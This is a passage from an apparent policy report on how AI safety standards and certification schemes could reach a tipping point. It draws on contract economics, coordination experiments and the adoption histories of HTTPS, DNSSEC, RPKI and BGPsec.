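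Tipping depends on increasing differences, meaning that a safety measure becomes more worthwhile as others adopt it, and not every measure has this property. The airline El Al inspected transferred bags as well as its own, so other airlines' lapses couldn't hurt it. A precaution that protects its user completely in this way becomes less worthwhile as others grow safer, so no group can tip the rest. A standard that fully protected a vendor from other companies' unsafe agents would have this problem.

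### How a cascade differs

In a cascade, one company's adoption brings in a second, the two together bring in a third, and so on. No single company in the example can start a cascade, since even A's influence is well below 9.5.

Now suppose A and B would lose only 0.5 by adopting alone, while the others would still lose 9.5. If E adopts, A and B each gain 0.5 by following, and the three companies' combined influence of 10 then brings in C and D. If A adopts first, B follows, but their combined influence is only 9, so nobody else joins. E can therefore start a full cascade even though it is the least influential company, while A, the most influential, can't. Ranking companies by influence alone can mislead a sponsor when some are much closer to adopting than others.

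A cascade takes little effort to start because the sponsor has to persuade only one company, but a single reluctant company can stop it, as in Granovetter's hypothetical riot. In a tipping set, several companies have to move together, or at least trust that the others will move. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) suggests that a sponsor may be able to work with a few key companies instead of all of them.

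### When influence is uneven

If influence isn't independent, Heal and Kunreuther's method still works, but the sponsor has to re-rank the remaining companies after each choice. For example, two vendors might serve the same customers, so the second adds little once the first has adopted. If influence isn't uniform, no single ranking by influence is enough.

In *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, Bernstein and Winter (2010) studied cases where participants benefit unequally from one another's participation, such as shopping malls and new technical standards. A small shop gains a lot from a famous store next door but brings it almost no benefit. They cite a study of US malls in which these large "anchor" stores occupied over 58% of the space but paid only 10% of the rent.

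One method compares companies in pairs. If B gains more from A's participation than A gains from B's, A ranks above B and should get better terms. Suppose that a cloud provider and a small vendor each need a benefit of 10 to adopt a standard. The vendor gains 8 if the provider adopts, and the provider gains 1 if the vendor does. A sponsor can pay the provider 10, so that it adopts whether or not the vendor does, and then pay the vendor only 2. Paying the vendor 10 and the provider 9 would cost 19 instead of 12. If each company gained 4.5 from the other, the total would be 15.5 in either order, so one-sided influence helps the sponsor.

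Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, modelled networks in which each link either benefits both companies or harms both. In this model, the order of adoption depends on how much each company values the network relative to its importance to its partners, and the company with the lowest ratio goes first. Having many business partners doesn't by itself put a company first, because each beneficial link makes it matter more to others but also increases what it gains. For an AI standard, this would favour starting with a famous developer that hardly needs the certificate, rather than a start-up that can't sell without one.

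### Subsidies and divide-and-conquer contracts

Paying one side of a market can start adoption on both. In the invented market, paying $10,000 of each operator's costs lowered the tipping point from 50% to 33% of integrators. Paying each integrator $10,000 would lower it just as far. If there were only 200 integrators, paying them would cost at most $2 million a year, compared with up to $10 million for the 1,000 operators. But an integrator could collect the money by adding a line to its contracts without ever reading an audit report.

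A subsidy that would be enough if everyone adopted can leave companies waiting for each other. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) gives an example in which adopting costs each of two parties 1 if both adopt and 2 if only one does. If a sponsor pays each party 1 to adopt, both adopting is an equilibrium, but so is neither adopting. To rule out the second outcome, the sponsor has to pay one party 2, so that it adopts whatever the other does. The other party, knowing this, adopts for 1.

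Economists call this approach divide and conquer. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) helped establish it. It pays identical companies different amounts. When companies differ, the order in which they adopt affects the total cost. In the five-company example, a sponsor would have to pay the amounts in the table, plus a small amount to make each company strictly prefer adopting.

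| Company | Payment if A comes first | Payment if E comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 0 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 0 | 8.5 |
| E | 0 | 9.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 28 |

If A, B and C trusted each other to adopt, 4.5 would cover their temporary losses. The other 10 is needed to get them to adopt without that trust. The payments can stop once all five have adopted. In Halac's example they have to continue, because each party loses 1 by adopting even when both adopt.

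The offers also have to be public. B will accept 4.5 only if it knows that A has been promised enough to adopt regardless. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can work under some conditions if they are public, but not if they are private and a company that gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. However, companies that learn that early movers get the most may hold out for an early mover's offer.

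Unequal payments may not always be necessary. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a scheme in which team members publicly choose between the messages "collaborate" and "monopolize", and the combination of messages sets their bonuses. The scheme secures full effort at the lowest possible cost without unequal bonuses. But it relies on a joint project that visibly succeeds or fails, which competing AI vendors don't have.

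A sponsor could also promise to cover each company's losses if too few others adopted. If the companies believed the promise, all five would adopt and the sponsor would pay nothing. But if only C, D and E adopted, the sponsor would owe them 16.5. Chan notes that contracts which depend on other parties' actions can easily produce a single equilibrium, but that sponsors often can't use them. Bernstein and Winter report no sign of such conditions in data on more than 2,500 mall stores, and suggest that complexity may be one reason.

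### Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

Under an assurance contract, companies that sign have to adopt the standard only if enough others sign too. Choosing the trigger is difficult. If all five companies in the example had to sign, none could lose by signing, but A could refuse until the others paid it. If any three signatures were enough, the contract might bind C, D and E, which would lose 16.5 between them. A better trigger would be a combined influence of at least 10, because any group that reaches it is a tipping set.

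Treaties use similar triggers, called minimum-participation clauses. The High Seas Treaty needed 60 ratifications. It reached that number in September 2025 and was due to take effect in January 2026, according to *Historic moment as High Seas Treaty reaches 60 ratifications* (2025). The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also took countries' emissions into account. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

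The economist Scott Barrett has studied how such agreements can last without a government to enforce them. *Earth stewardship* cites him for the point that a prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem if each country preferred to act as long as most others did. But a participation clause can't create that preference.

In the free-riding example from the adoption game, each company gets 2 if all adopt, but a company that is the only one not to adopt gets 5. A pledge that took effect only if every company signed would be worth signing, because each company would get 2 if the pledge took effect and 0 if it didn't. If the pledge needed only 80% of companies, signatories would get 0.8 and outsiders 4, so each company would prefer that others sign. Even a unanimous pledge would need inspections and penalties, because a signatory could still get 5 by secretly breaking it.

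Members can also enforce an agreement by adjusting their own efforts. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that countries in an environmental coalition do more when another country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving. But Barrett found in 1994 that such agreements could keep many countries in only when full cooperation added little to what they would achieve separately.

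Conditional contracts become harder to use as the group grows. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) showed that a sponsor can reach an efficient outcome by making each party's terms depend on what the others say. But with many parties and a little noise, the method fails because no party expects its own answer to change the result. Assurance contracts are therefore more promising for a handful of frontier developers than for hundreds of agent vendors.

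An assurance contract also differs from a simple promise to follow others. If all five companies promise to adopt once the others have, they can all keep their word forever without anyone adopting. An unconditional promise avoids this deadlock. If A, B and C promise to adopt whatever happens, and D and E believe them, all five adopt. But each of the three risks a loss if the other two back out.

Either kind of promise has to be believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor could not abandon, or could abandon only at a loss. It warns that the ability to commit can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

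AI companies already make "if-then" commitments, but most don't depend on what rivals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as responses to a model's capabilities, such as tighter security if a model could help novices make biological weapons. Some conditions do concern rivals, but they loosen the commitment. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes an Anthropic proposal under which a developer could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same capability threshold without them.

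Mengesha tentatively proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file if-then plans for specified emergencies. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when a trigger in their plans occurred. The registry would mainly coordinate responses to failures, but the bonds could also give others more reason to believe a company's pledge to adopt a standard.

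*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that future AI agents that develop AI or run companies could commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, if others did the same. This would work only if people couldn't easily override the commitment. If the commitment depended on changing an agent's weights, for instance, the user could shut the agent down.

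### Purchasing requirements

A large buyer can make staying out expensive without waiting for other buyers. In the invented market with q at 0.8, half of integrators have to ask for certificates before adoption grows. If a government could require certificates from suppliers to a fixed group of integrators, that group would need to include only about 37.5% of integrators, assuming they are otherwise typical. The share is smaller because these integrators keep asking even when few operators are certified.

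If the government requires 40% of integrators to ask operators for the certificate, 30% of operators certify. That persuades a tenth of the other integrators to ask for it too, which raises the share asking to 46%, and adoption grows until everyone has joined. The government could then drop the requirement. If the requirement covers only 35% of integrators, adoption stops at 20% of operators, and the certificate remains confined to government suppliers.

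A requirement can raise the prices buyers pay and reduce the number of bids they receive. It can also fail because there aren't enough auditors or because the costs to small suppliers become politically unacceptable, as happened with the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme. Vendors may also certify one product for the buyer that requires it and leave their other products unchanged. Private companies can have similar leverage if others depend on them for access to customers. Browser makers, for example, used this leverage to press websites to adopt encryption.

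Restrictions on outsiders can also reduce free riding. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded in part because its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members, according to *Earth stewardship*. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two purposes for such restrictions: encouraging countries to join and stopping non-members from benefiting without making similar efforts.

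Penalties are probably more useful later than at the start. Using a model of climate cooperation, *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards matter most when few parties cooperate, and that the best policy switches to punishment once cooperation reaches a certain level. A similar approach for an AI standard would be to subsidise the first adopters and require certificates only after there are enough certified suppliers to choose from.

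*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies the same idea to a voluntary code for the evidence behind AI safety claims. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would pay for disclosure and outside checks that its rivals avoided. Conferences could therefore make compliance a condition of publication, governments could write the code into purchasing rules, and funders could spend perhaps 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Navaie acknowledges that none of this would remove the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

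### Insurance and liability

An insurer can offer certified operators a discount if it expects them to make fewer or smaller claims. The discount doesn't depend on how many others have certified, so it helps early adopters as much as late ones. But it may be small compared with the cost of compliance. A 10% discount on a $50,000 annual premium saves an operator $5,000 a year, which would move the tipping point in the invented market only from 50% of operators to about 46%.

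An insurer also needs evidence that certification reduces claims, and it won't have much while few operators are certified. If it overestimates the reduction and offers certified operators too large a discount, it loses money and withdraws the offer. An insurer that covers many connected companies has an additional reason to offer a discount, because an accident at one client can cause claims from others. The company behind AIUC-1 combines certification with insurance, which gives it a reason to care about accidents as well as fees.

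A legal safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it followed a named standard. Like an insurance discount, it benefits a company even if no others adopt the standard. The cost falls on people harmed by a compliant company, who may be unable to recover their losses. If the certificate alone is enough for protection, a safe harbour will appeal most to vendors with the most to lose from lawsuits, and a weak standard could shield careless companies.

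Widespread adoption of a standard helps adopters show that they took reasonable care and raises the legal risk for companies that stay out. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, and that a precaution with general expert support can become the expected practice even if not every company takes it.

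The same rule gives little help to a new standard, because a company can point out that almost nobody else follows it, though that defence doesn't always succeed. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though carrying them wasn't yet general custom. But radios were cheap and plainly useful, and it would be harder to persuade a court to hold a company liable for skipping an expensive AI audit with little record of preventing accidents.

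### When antitrust law limits coordination

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They can usually develop a safety standard together if it is open to everyone, has a genuine safety purpose and leaves each company free to decide whether to adopt it. The legal risk is greater if they agree to delay products until all of them are certified, pass on certification costs at an agreed price, or jointly refuse to deal with uncertified companies. A buyer that decides on its own to require a certificate faces much less legal risk than a group that agrees to require one.

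Using a standards body doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In 1988, the US Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The steel industry had presented its opposition as a matter of fire safety.

This matters for tipping because the most influential companies are often the largest competitors, whose agreements regulators have most reason to examine. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reported in September that the three rivals had been working together on safety for several weeks. Later that month, the signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to the blog post *Incumbent Advantage*, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,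 which enforces US antitrust law, has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs.

An independent sponsor can reduce the antitrust risk by making a separate public offer to each company and keeping the standard open to smaller rivals. The sponsor would still need legal advice before collecting conditional pledges, because competitors can break antitrust law by coordinating through an intermediary.

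## Thresholds measured in experiments and in internet security

Laboratory experiments have measured how many people must change before the rest follow, with results ranging from a few per cent to nearly everyone. Internet engineers have faced the same question with security protocols, one of which spread to nearly the whole web while another has hardly been deployed.

### Groups that depend on their weakest member

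In the best-known experiment on failed coordination, groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*). Each student got 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

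Everyone did best if all chose 7, and nobody then had a reason to change. Yet within ten rounds, 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort.

Suppose the only choices are 1 and 7. Choosing 1 earns 70 cents for certain, so choosing 7 earns at least as much on average only if there is at least an even chance that nobody else chooses 1. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would have to be about 95% likely to choose 7. With a single partner, 50% is enough. When students played in fixed pairs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner also mattered.

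After the first ten rounds, the experimenters removed the cost of effort for some groups, which worked much like a temporary subsidy. By the fifth round without the cost, 96% of the students were choosing 7. Within five rounds of the cost being restored, 84% had reached the lowest effort. In the invented market of 1,000 operators, a sponsor could stop paying once adoption had passed the tipping point, but in the experiment the tipping point was so close to 100% that even near-universal adoption didn't last.

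Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that this evidence amounts to only seven independent observations, because students in the same group influence each other. Crawford reports that other researchers have found similar results.

An AI standard would resemble this game if one company's accident could destroy the benefit for everyone, for instance by turning the public against all AI agents. A certificate that helps win contracts is probably closer to another game van Huyck and colleagues ran, in which earnings depended on the group's median effort. One careless member couldn't bring down the whole group's earnings, but almost every group of nine settled on the median of its first round and stayed there, even when that level was mediocre.

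### Committed minorities

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a face, and both people typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name.

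The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name, regardless of the outcome. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and all five attempts failed, with an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name each time. In one pair of groups, the failed and successful attempts differed by a single confederate.

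The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold lay between the two. In the researchers' model, the threshold depends on how many past rounds people take into account, because people with long memories give up an old habit less easily. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal.

In the naming experiment, neither name was better, and the confederates had no earnings to protect. A vendor that certifies before its rivals has to pay for certification, and may give up when the money runs out.

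### Leaving a harmful norm

In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied people who could lose by switching. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, a student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over the rounds, one student after another began to earn more from green, until green was better for all. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose colour was rare, so the first to switch paid the most.

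If b is the extra income from the better colour and p is the largest penalty, the tipping point is

0.5 − 0.5(b/p)

At this share, switching becomes worthwhile even for a student who doesn't expect to influence anyone. For example, if b is 40% of p, the tipping point is 30%. The tipping point is always below one half when green is better, because a student who stays with blue also pays more penalties as others leave. In the adoption game the tipping point could be higher, since a company that stayed out lost nothing when others joined.

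Andreoni and colleagues varied the payoffs and the information that students received.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| News of what students in other groups came to prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
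| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first four to back the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

A poll worked about as well as making the switch much more profitable, even though it changed no payoffs. Rewarding the first movers produced pioneers every time, but only half of the groups given this reward tipped. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that such rewards leave out the people who are slightly less willing to move, and whom the pioneers need. Instant information mostly discouraged people because it showed them that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. A scheme that publishes a live count of its certificates might have the same problem in its first year.

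When students could set the penalty, they raised it over time, especially after paying large penalties. They were trying to avoid the costs of a transition that would have benefited them. Most of those who led a change would have earned more if everybody had kept choosing blue.

A poll of AI vendors would be less reliable, since vendors can claim to favour a standard that they don't intend to adopt.

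### AI agents and the range of thresholds

Populations of AI agents can tip too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, had language models play a naming game like Centola's, choosing words from a fixed list and remembering recent rounds. Some agents were committed, meaning they always used the same word. In a population built on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A rival replaced one word without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could bring the original word back.

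The threshold therefore depended on which two words were competing, the model, and the population size. This suggests that the threshold for adopting a new standard may also depend on what it has to displace. Vendors may give up an unpopular questionnaire more readily than a certificate their customers already know.

Flint and colleagues also found that a population could sometimes reach a word more easily by first adopting another one. Such detours could make an otherwise impossible change feasible, but fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change. They cite a study of people which suggests that an intermediate practice can also become entrenched. A sponsor that starts with an easy standard and hopes to tighten it later therefore risks entrenching the easy one.

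Earlier estimates collected by Flint and colleagues also vary widely. The threshold is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models and 30–40% in accounts of women in leadership positions. Studies of linguistic, political and social change describe successful minorities as small as 0.3%.

### Why no percentage carries over to companies

Centola's 25% is the share of people who never waver, while Andreoni's 30% is the share who must have switched, for whatever reason, before others gain by switching. A sponsor that recruited 25% of vendors with a one-year discount would meet neither threshold, because those vendors could leave and the others might still lose money by joining.

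The participants in these experiments were also interchangeable, unlike companies. If five of 100 vendors make 80% of sales, certifying the 25 smallest might cover 2% of sales, and most buyers would never come across a certificate. Companies also deal with particular customers and suppliers rather than random partners, so a standard can spread within one industry without reaching others.

Even when companies are equal, the threshold depends on costs and benefits. In the invented market, it ranged from 33% to 100% depending on the quality of the scheme. The experiments give good reason to believe that tipping points exist and that expectations can keep a group from crossing one, but a sponsor still has to work out where the tipping point lies for its own scheme.

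### Models of internet security

Internet security protocols, like safety standards, are mostly voluntary and cost money to adopt, and much of their benefit can depend on who else uses them. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) writes the benefit to user i as bᵢ(A), where A is the set of all adopters, including i. In this model, the benefit never falls as A grows, and the cost of adopting stays the same. As in the adoption game, adoption can't start without help if nobody gains by adopting alone.

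Whether adoption is profitable depends on who else adopts, as well as how many. Suppose that adopting costs 10 and that each network gains 1 from every ordinary partner that adopts. If ten ordinary networks adopt together, each gains 9 and so loses 1 overall. But if a bank and its payment processor each gain 12 from a secure link to the other, both can profit from adopting even if no one else does. A standard can therefore start in a small cluster of companies that depend heavily on each other, even when very few networks have adopted it overall.

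*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated the adoption of these protocols on a map of the real internet. The internet is made up of many separate networks, run by companies, universities and governments, that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. BGP by itself cannot check these announcements, so a network can attract other people's traffic by making a false one.

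In the simulation, some networks start with a secure version of BGP. In each round, every other network calculates how much adopting it would reduce the chance that a single malicious network could divert its traffic. It adopts if the reduction exceeds a fixed threshold, which represents the cost of adopting. When the 25 best-connected networks started with the secure version, every other network eventually adopted it if the threshold was below 2.3 percentage points, but almost none did if the threshold was just above that.

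The choice of first adopters mattered. Starting with those 25 networks still worked when adoption costs were much higher than starting with all US government or university networks could overcome, although each of these groups was about ten times as large. The best-connected networks carry most of the traffic, so securing them makes adoption more useful to everybody else.

Stricter security didn't always help adoption. If attackers could read all routing messages, a protocol that checked only the start of a route spread almost as easily as one that checked the whole route. Chan and colleagues think this is because the stricter protocol has little advantage until many networks have joined. If attackers could read only the messages sent to them, the stricter protocol also protected early adopters better, and it could spread even at about ten times the cost. An extra requirement in an AI standard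 might similarly help adoption only if the first companies to meet it benefit.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 2.3 points does not correspond to a dollar amount. Networks in the simulation also never abandon the protocol, so the model can show adoption stalling but not collapsing.

### When better protection reduces adoption

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, modelled a network in which computers can catch viruses from their neighbours and each owner decides whether to pay for protection. A related paper, *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols* (2008), warns that early adopters may gain much less than they pay. Lelarge and Bolot also found that improving a security product can lead fewer people to adopt it.

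An owner's incentive to buy protection is the amount by which it reduces their risk. The hypothetical figures below show how that reduction can grow or shrink as other owners buy protection.

| | Risk of infection if nobody else is protected | Risk of infection if everybody else is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak product, owner doesn't buy | 90% | 60% |
| Weak product, owner buys | 80% | 20% |
| Perfect product, owner doesn't buy | 90% | 10% |
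| Perfect product, owner buys | 0% | 0% |

With the weak product, buying reduces an owner's risk by 10 percentage points when nobody else has bought it and by 40 when everybody else has. If the price is worth 35 points to an owner, universal adoption can last, but nobody would buy first. With the perfect product, the reduction falls from 90 points to 10 as others buy. At the same price, early owners buy, but if the reduction falls steadily, adoption stops at about 69% because the remaining owners are safe enough without the product. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) derives the condition that determines whether the incentive to buy rises or falls as others buy.

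Fewer people buy the perfect product, but the group's average risk is about 11%, compared with 20% when everyone has the weak one. Ranking the products by number of adopters would therefore wrongly favor the weak one.

### The encrypted web

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website using the SSL protocol or its successor, TLS, and uses a certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the site it requested. By 2007, shops and banks relied on HTTPS, and *Security Protocol Failures* (Hallam-Baker, 2007) described SSL and TLS as the only internet security protocols in use everywhere. But most ordinary pages were still unencrypted.

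Most of the growth in HTTPS use came later. The share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to half in January 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Google's figures for Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and the company said in 2025 that they had mostly levelled off since.

A site that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors' passwords even if no other site does, because browsers already support it. Site owners used to have to do some fiddly manual work and usually pay an annual fee. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer with sponsors such as Mozilla and Cisco, opened a free, automated service to the public.

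Browser makers could also penalise sites that didn't adopt HTTPS. From January 2017, Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it labelled all unencrypted pages. Each site that switched made it easier for browsers to warn about the rest. If Chrome had labelled every unencrypted page in 2015, it would have flagged most of the web, and users would probably have learned to ignore the warning. In 2025, Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS.

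Browser warnings can't explain the whole rise in HTTPS, which had reached half of Firefox page loads by the time the first warnings appeared. Google had used HTTPS as a minor factor in its search rankings since 2014. Browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only over encrypted connections. A few very popular sites account for a large share of page loads, so their decisions could change the figures without influencing other sites.

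Selling security together with something else has worked before. Hallam-Baker cites a study of SSH, a tool for controlling remote computers, which concluded that it succeeded because of its extra functions rather than its security features. He also gives an example of a failure that a lack of other users doesn't explain. By 2007, the main email programs had supported S/MIME, a standard for encrypted messages, for almost a decade, but few people used it. He thought it didn't meet users' real needs, above all ease of use, a problem that more early adopters wouldn't have fixed.

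### Signed names: DNSSEC

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into a computer's numerical address. A forged DNS answer can send the bank's customers to a criminal's computer. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS answers so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can detect forgeries.

In DNSSEC, the key at each level confirms the keys at the level below. The root key, at the top, confirms the key for .com, which confirms the key of every signed name ending in .com. CircleID's *DNSSEC Once More With Feeling* explains that the designers intended DNSSEC for universal adoption, with all trust resting on the root key. Goldberg (2012), in *Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, notes that a name server can't join until the level above it has. Sweden signed its national domain, .se, in 2005, but the root wasn't signed until 2010.

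The owner of a domain name, or the company that hosts it, has to sign it, but only users whose resolvers check signatures benefit. A mistake with the keys can make the name unreachable for those same users. Early adopters therefore took on a new risk for little protection. Resolvers that check signatures can reject forged answers for signed names, but they still accept unsigned names, so an owner who doesn't sign loses nothing.

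Around 2023, owners had signed only about 4% of .com names. More than half of .nl names were signed, and the Dutch national registry had given resellers a discount for signed names since 2012.

The success of HTTPS may have made DNSSEC less valuable. A forged DNS answer can still send a bank's customer to the wrong computer, but the browser will usually show a warning because that computer lacks the bank's certificate. Domain owners who don't adopt DNSSEC may be making a sensible choice rather than waiting for each other.

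### Secure routing: RPKI and BGPsec

In April 2010, a faulty router at China Telecom announced routes to about 50,000 blocks of addresses belonging to others, and may have intercepted some of their traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps prevent this by letting the holder of a block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record.

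Publishing a record costs little because the regional registries that hand out addresses have offered to host records at no extra charge since about 2011. Networks that check records pay for software and staff time, and risk blocking legitimate traffic because of somebody's outdated record. The system only works if some networks publish records and others check them. But when one large carrier checks records, it also protects the many smaller networks that depend on it. AT&T began rejecting false announcements from its peers in February 2019, and other large carriers followed. By May 2024, valid records covered just over half of the routes in IPv4, the older and more widely used address system.

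Carriers still accept routes that have no record, because refusing them would cut off a large part of the internet. But some other companies apply pressure, such as Amazon's cloud service, which requires a record from customers who bring their own IP addresses.

RPKI confirms only where a route ends. A malicious network can still pretend to have a direct link to the rightful holder and attract traffic that way. BGPsec would stop this by having each network on a route sign the announcement. Much like the weakest-link game, it protects a route only if every network on it has adopted the standard. If a random half of all networks adopted BGPsec, only about 6% of routes through four networks would be fully secure. At 90% adoption, 66% would be.

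Goldberg describes a simulation she ran with Gill and Schapira of how BGPsec might spread even if networks care about income from traffic rather than security. Networks that have adopted it choose the secure route when two routes are otherwise equally good, so a carrier that hasn't adopted it loses customers' traffic to one that has. Five large carriers and five content companies, including Google and Facebook, adopt first. Each remaining carrier then adopts if doing so would raise its traffic by more than 5%. In the end, 85% of networks adopt.

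Carriers that adopted gained traffic at first, but lost most of the gain as their rivals adopted too. Carriers that didn't adopt couldn't regain the traffic they had lost. The result also depends on carriers setting up a simple version of the protocol for customers that carry no traffic for others, which make up 85% of all networks.

Goldberg expected networks to start introducing BGPsec in about five years. Engineers published the standard in 2017, but networks have hardly used it. This doesn't refute the simulation, because no ten companies of that size ever adopted BGPsec first, but it shows that the potential for a cascade is of little use if nobody has a reason to start one.

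### Falling costs or a tipping point?

The four protocols differ in who bears the cost and in what an early adopter gets for it.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | RPKI | BGPsec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Site owners; sponsors of free certificates | Name owners, their hosts and resolver operators | Address holders, registries and the networks that check | Every network on a route |
| Who gains | Visitors and site owners | Users whose resolvers check | Address holders and anyone behind a network that checks | Users of fully secured routes |
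| Does an early adopter gain alone? | Yes | Hardly | No, but one large carrier that checks is a big help | No |
| Who could penalise non-adopters | Browser makers, which did | Resolvers and browsers, which mostly haven't | Large carriers and cloud companies, which have done so only in part | Carriers, by preferring secure routes |
| Adoption | 95–99% of Chrome page loads, about 2020 | About 4% of .com names, 2023 | Just over half of IPv4 routes, May 2024 | Almost none |

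Falling cost alone could explain much of this. Site owners differ in how much they value encryption, so a steady fall in its price would lead a few to adopt it at first, then many, then the last few. The adoption curve would look like tipping even if owners did not influence each other.

Several large hosting companies sign names with DNSSEC at no extra charge, but most owners of .com names still haven't taken up the offer. The Dutch discount suggests that financial incentives help when they go to the resellers who would do the signing, since .nl and .com use the same protocol. It doesn't show that adoption has passed a tipping point, because nobody knows how many resellers would keep signing names without the discount.

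RPKI is evidence against the view that a standard needs penalties to spread. It reached half of all routes even though carriers still accept the other half. Low cost and record checks by a few influential networks seem to have been enough to get that far, but they may not be enough to bring in the rest.

The clearest test of whether HTTPS adoption has passed a tipping point would be to make certificates expensive again. Let's Encrypt, which issues them for free, still depends on sponsors, so adoption is still partly subsidized. If it closed, most sites would probably buy certificates elsewhere, because browser warnings would now drive visitors away. If it had closed in 2015, many sites would have gone back to unencrypted pages, and few of their visitors would have noticed.

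## How a scheme can spread while its quality falls

Widespread adoption is good only if certified companies deserve their certificates. In the invented market of 1,000 operators, integrators knew the scheme's quality, q. Suppose instead that they assume q is 0.8 whatever the verifier does, and that the verifier drops its hardest tests, which saves each operator $10,000 a year. This lowers the tipping point by the same amount as a sponsor's payment of $10,000 to each operator did. Unlike the subsidy, a weaker test doesn't need funding, and its costs appear only when accidents happen. If buyers can't tell a weak standard from a strict one, the market can therefore tip towards the weak one more easily.

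### Joining to borrow a reputation

A weak company can gain from membership because outsiders judge it by the average member. If the 60 safe and 40 unsafe refund-agent vendors from the earlier example all join a club that checks nothing, a buyer will expect any member's agent to cost it an extra $180,000. Compared with a market where buyers know which vendors are safe, an unsafe vendor is $270,000 better off and a safe one $180,000 worse off. This is adverse selection, in which the companies that do a scheme the most harm have the most to gain from joining. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) also lists moral hazard, which here means that members make less effort because nobody can see it.

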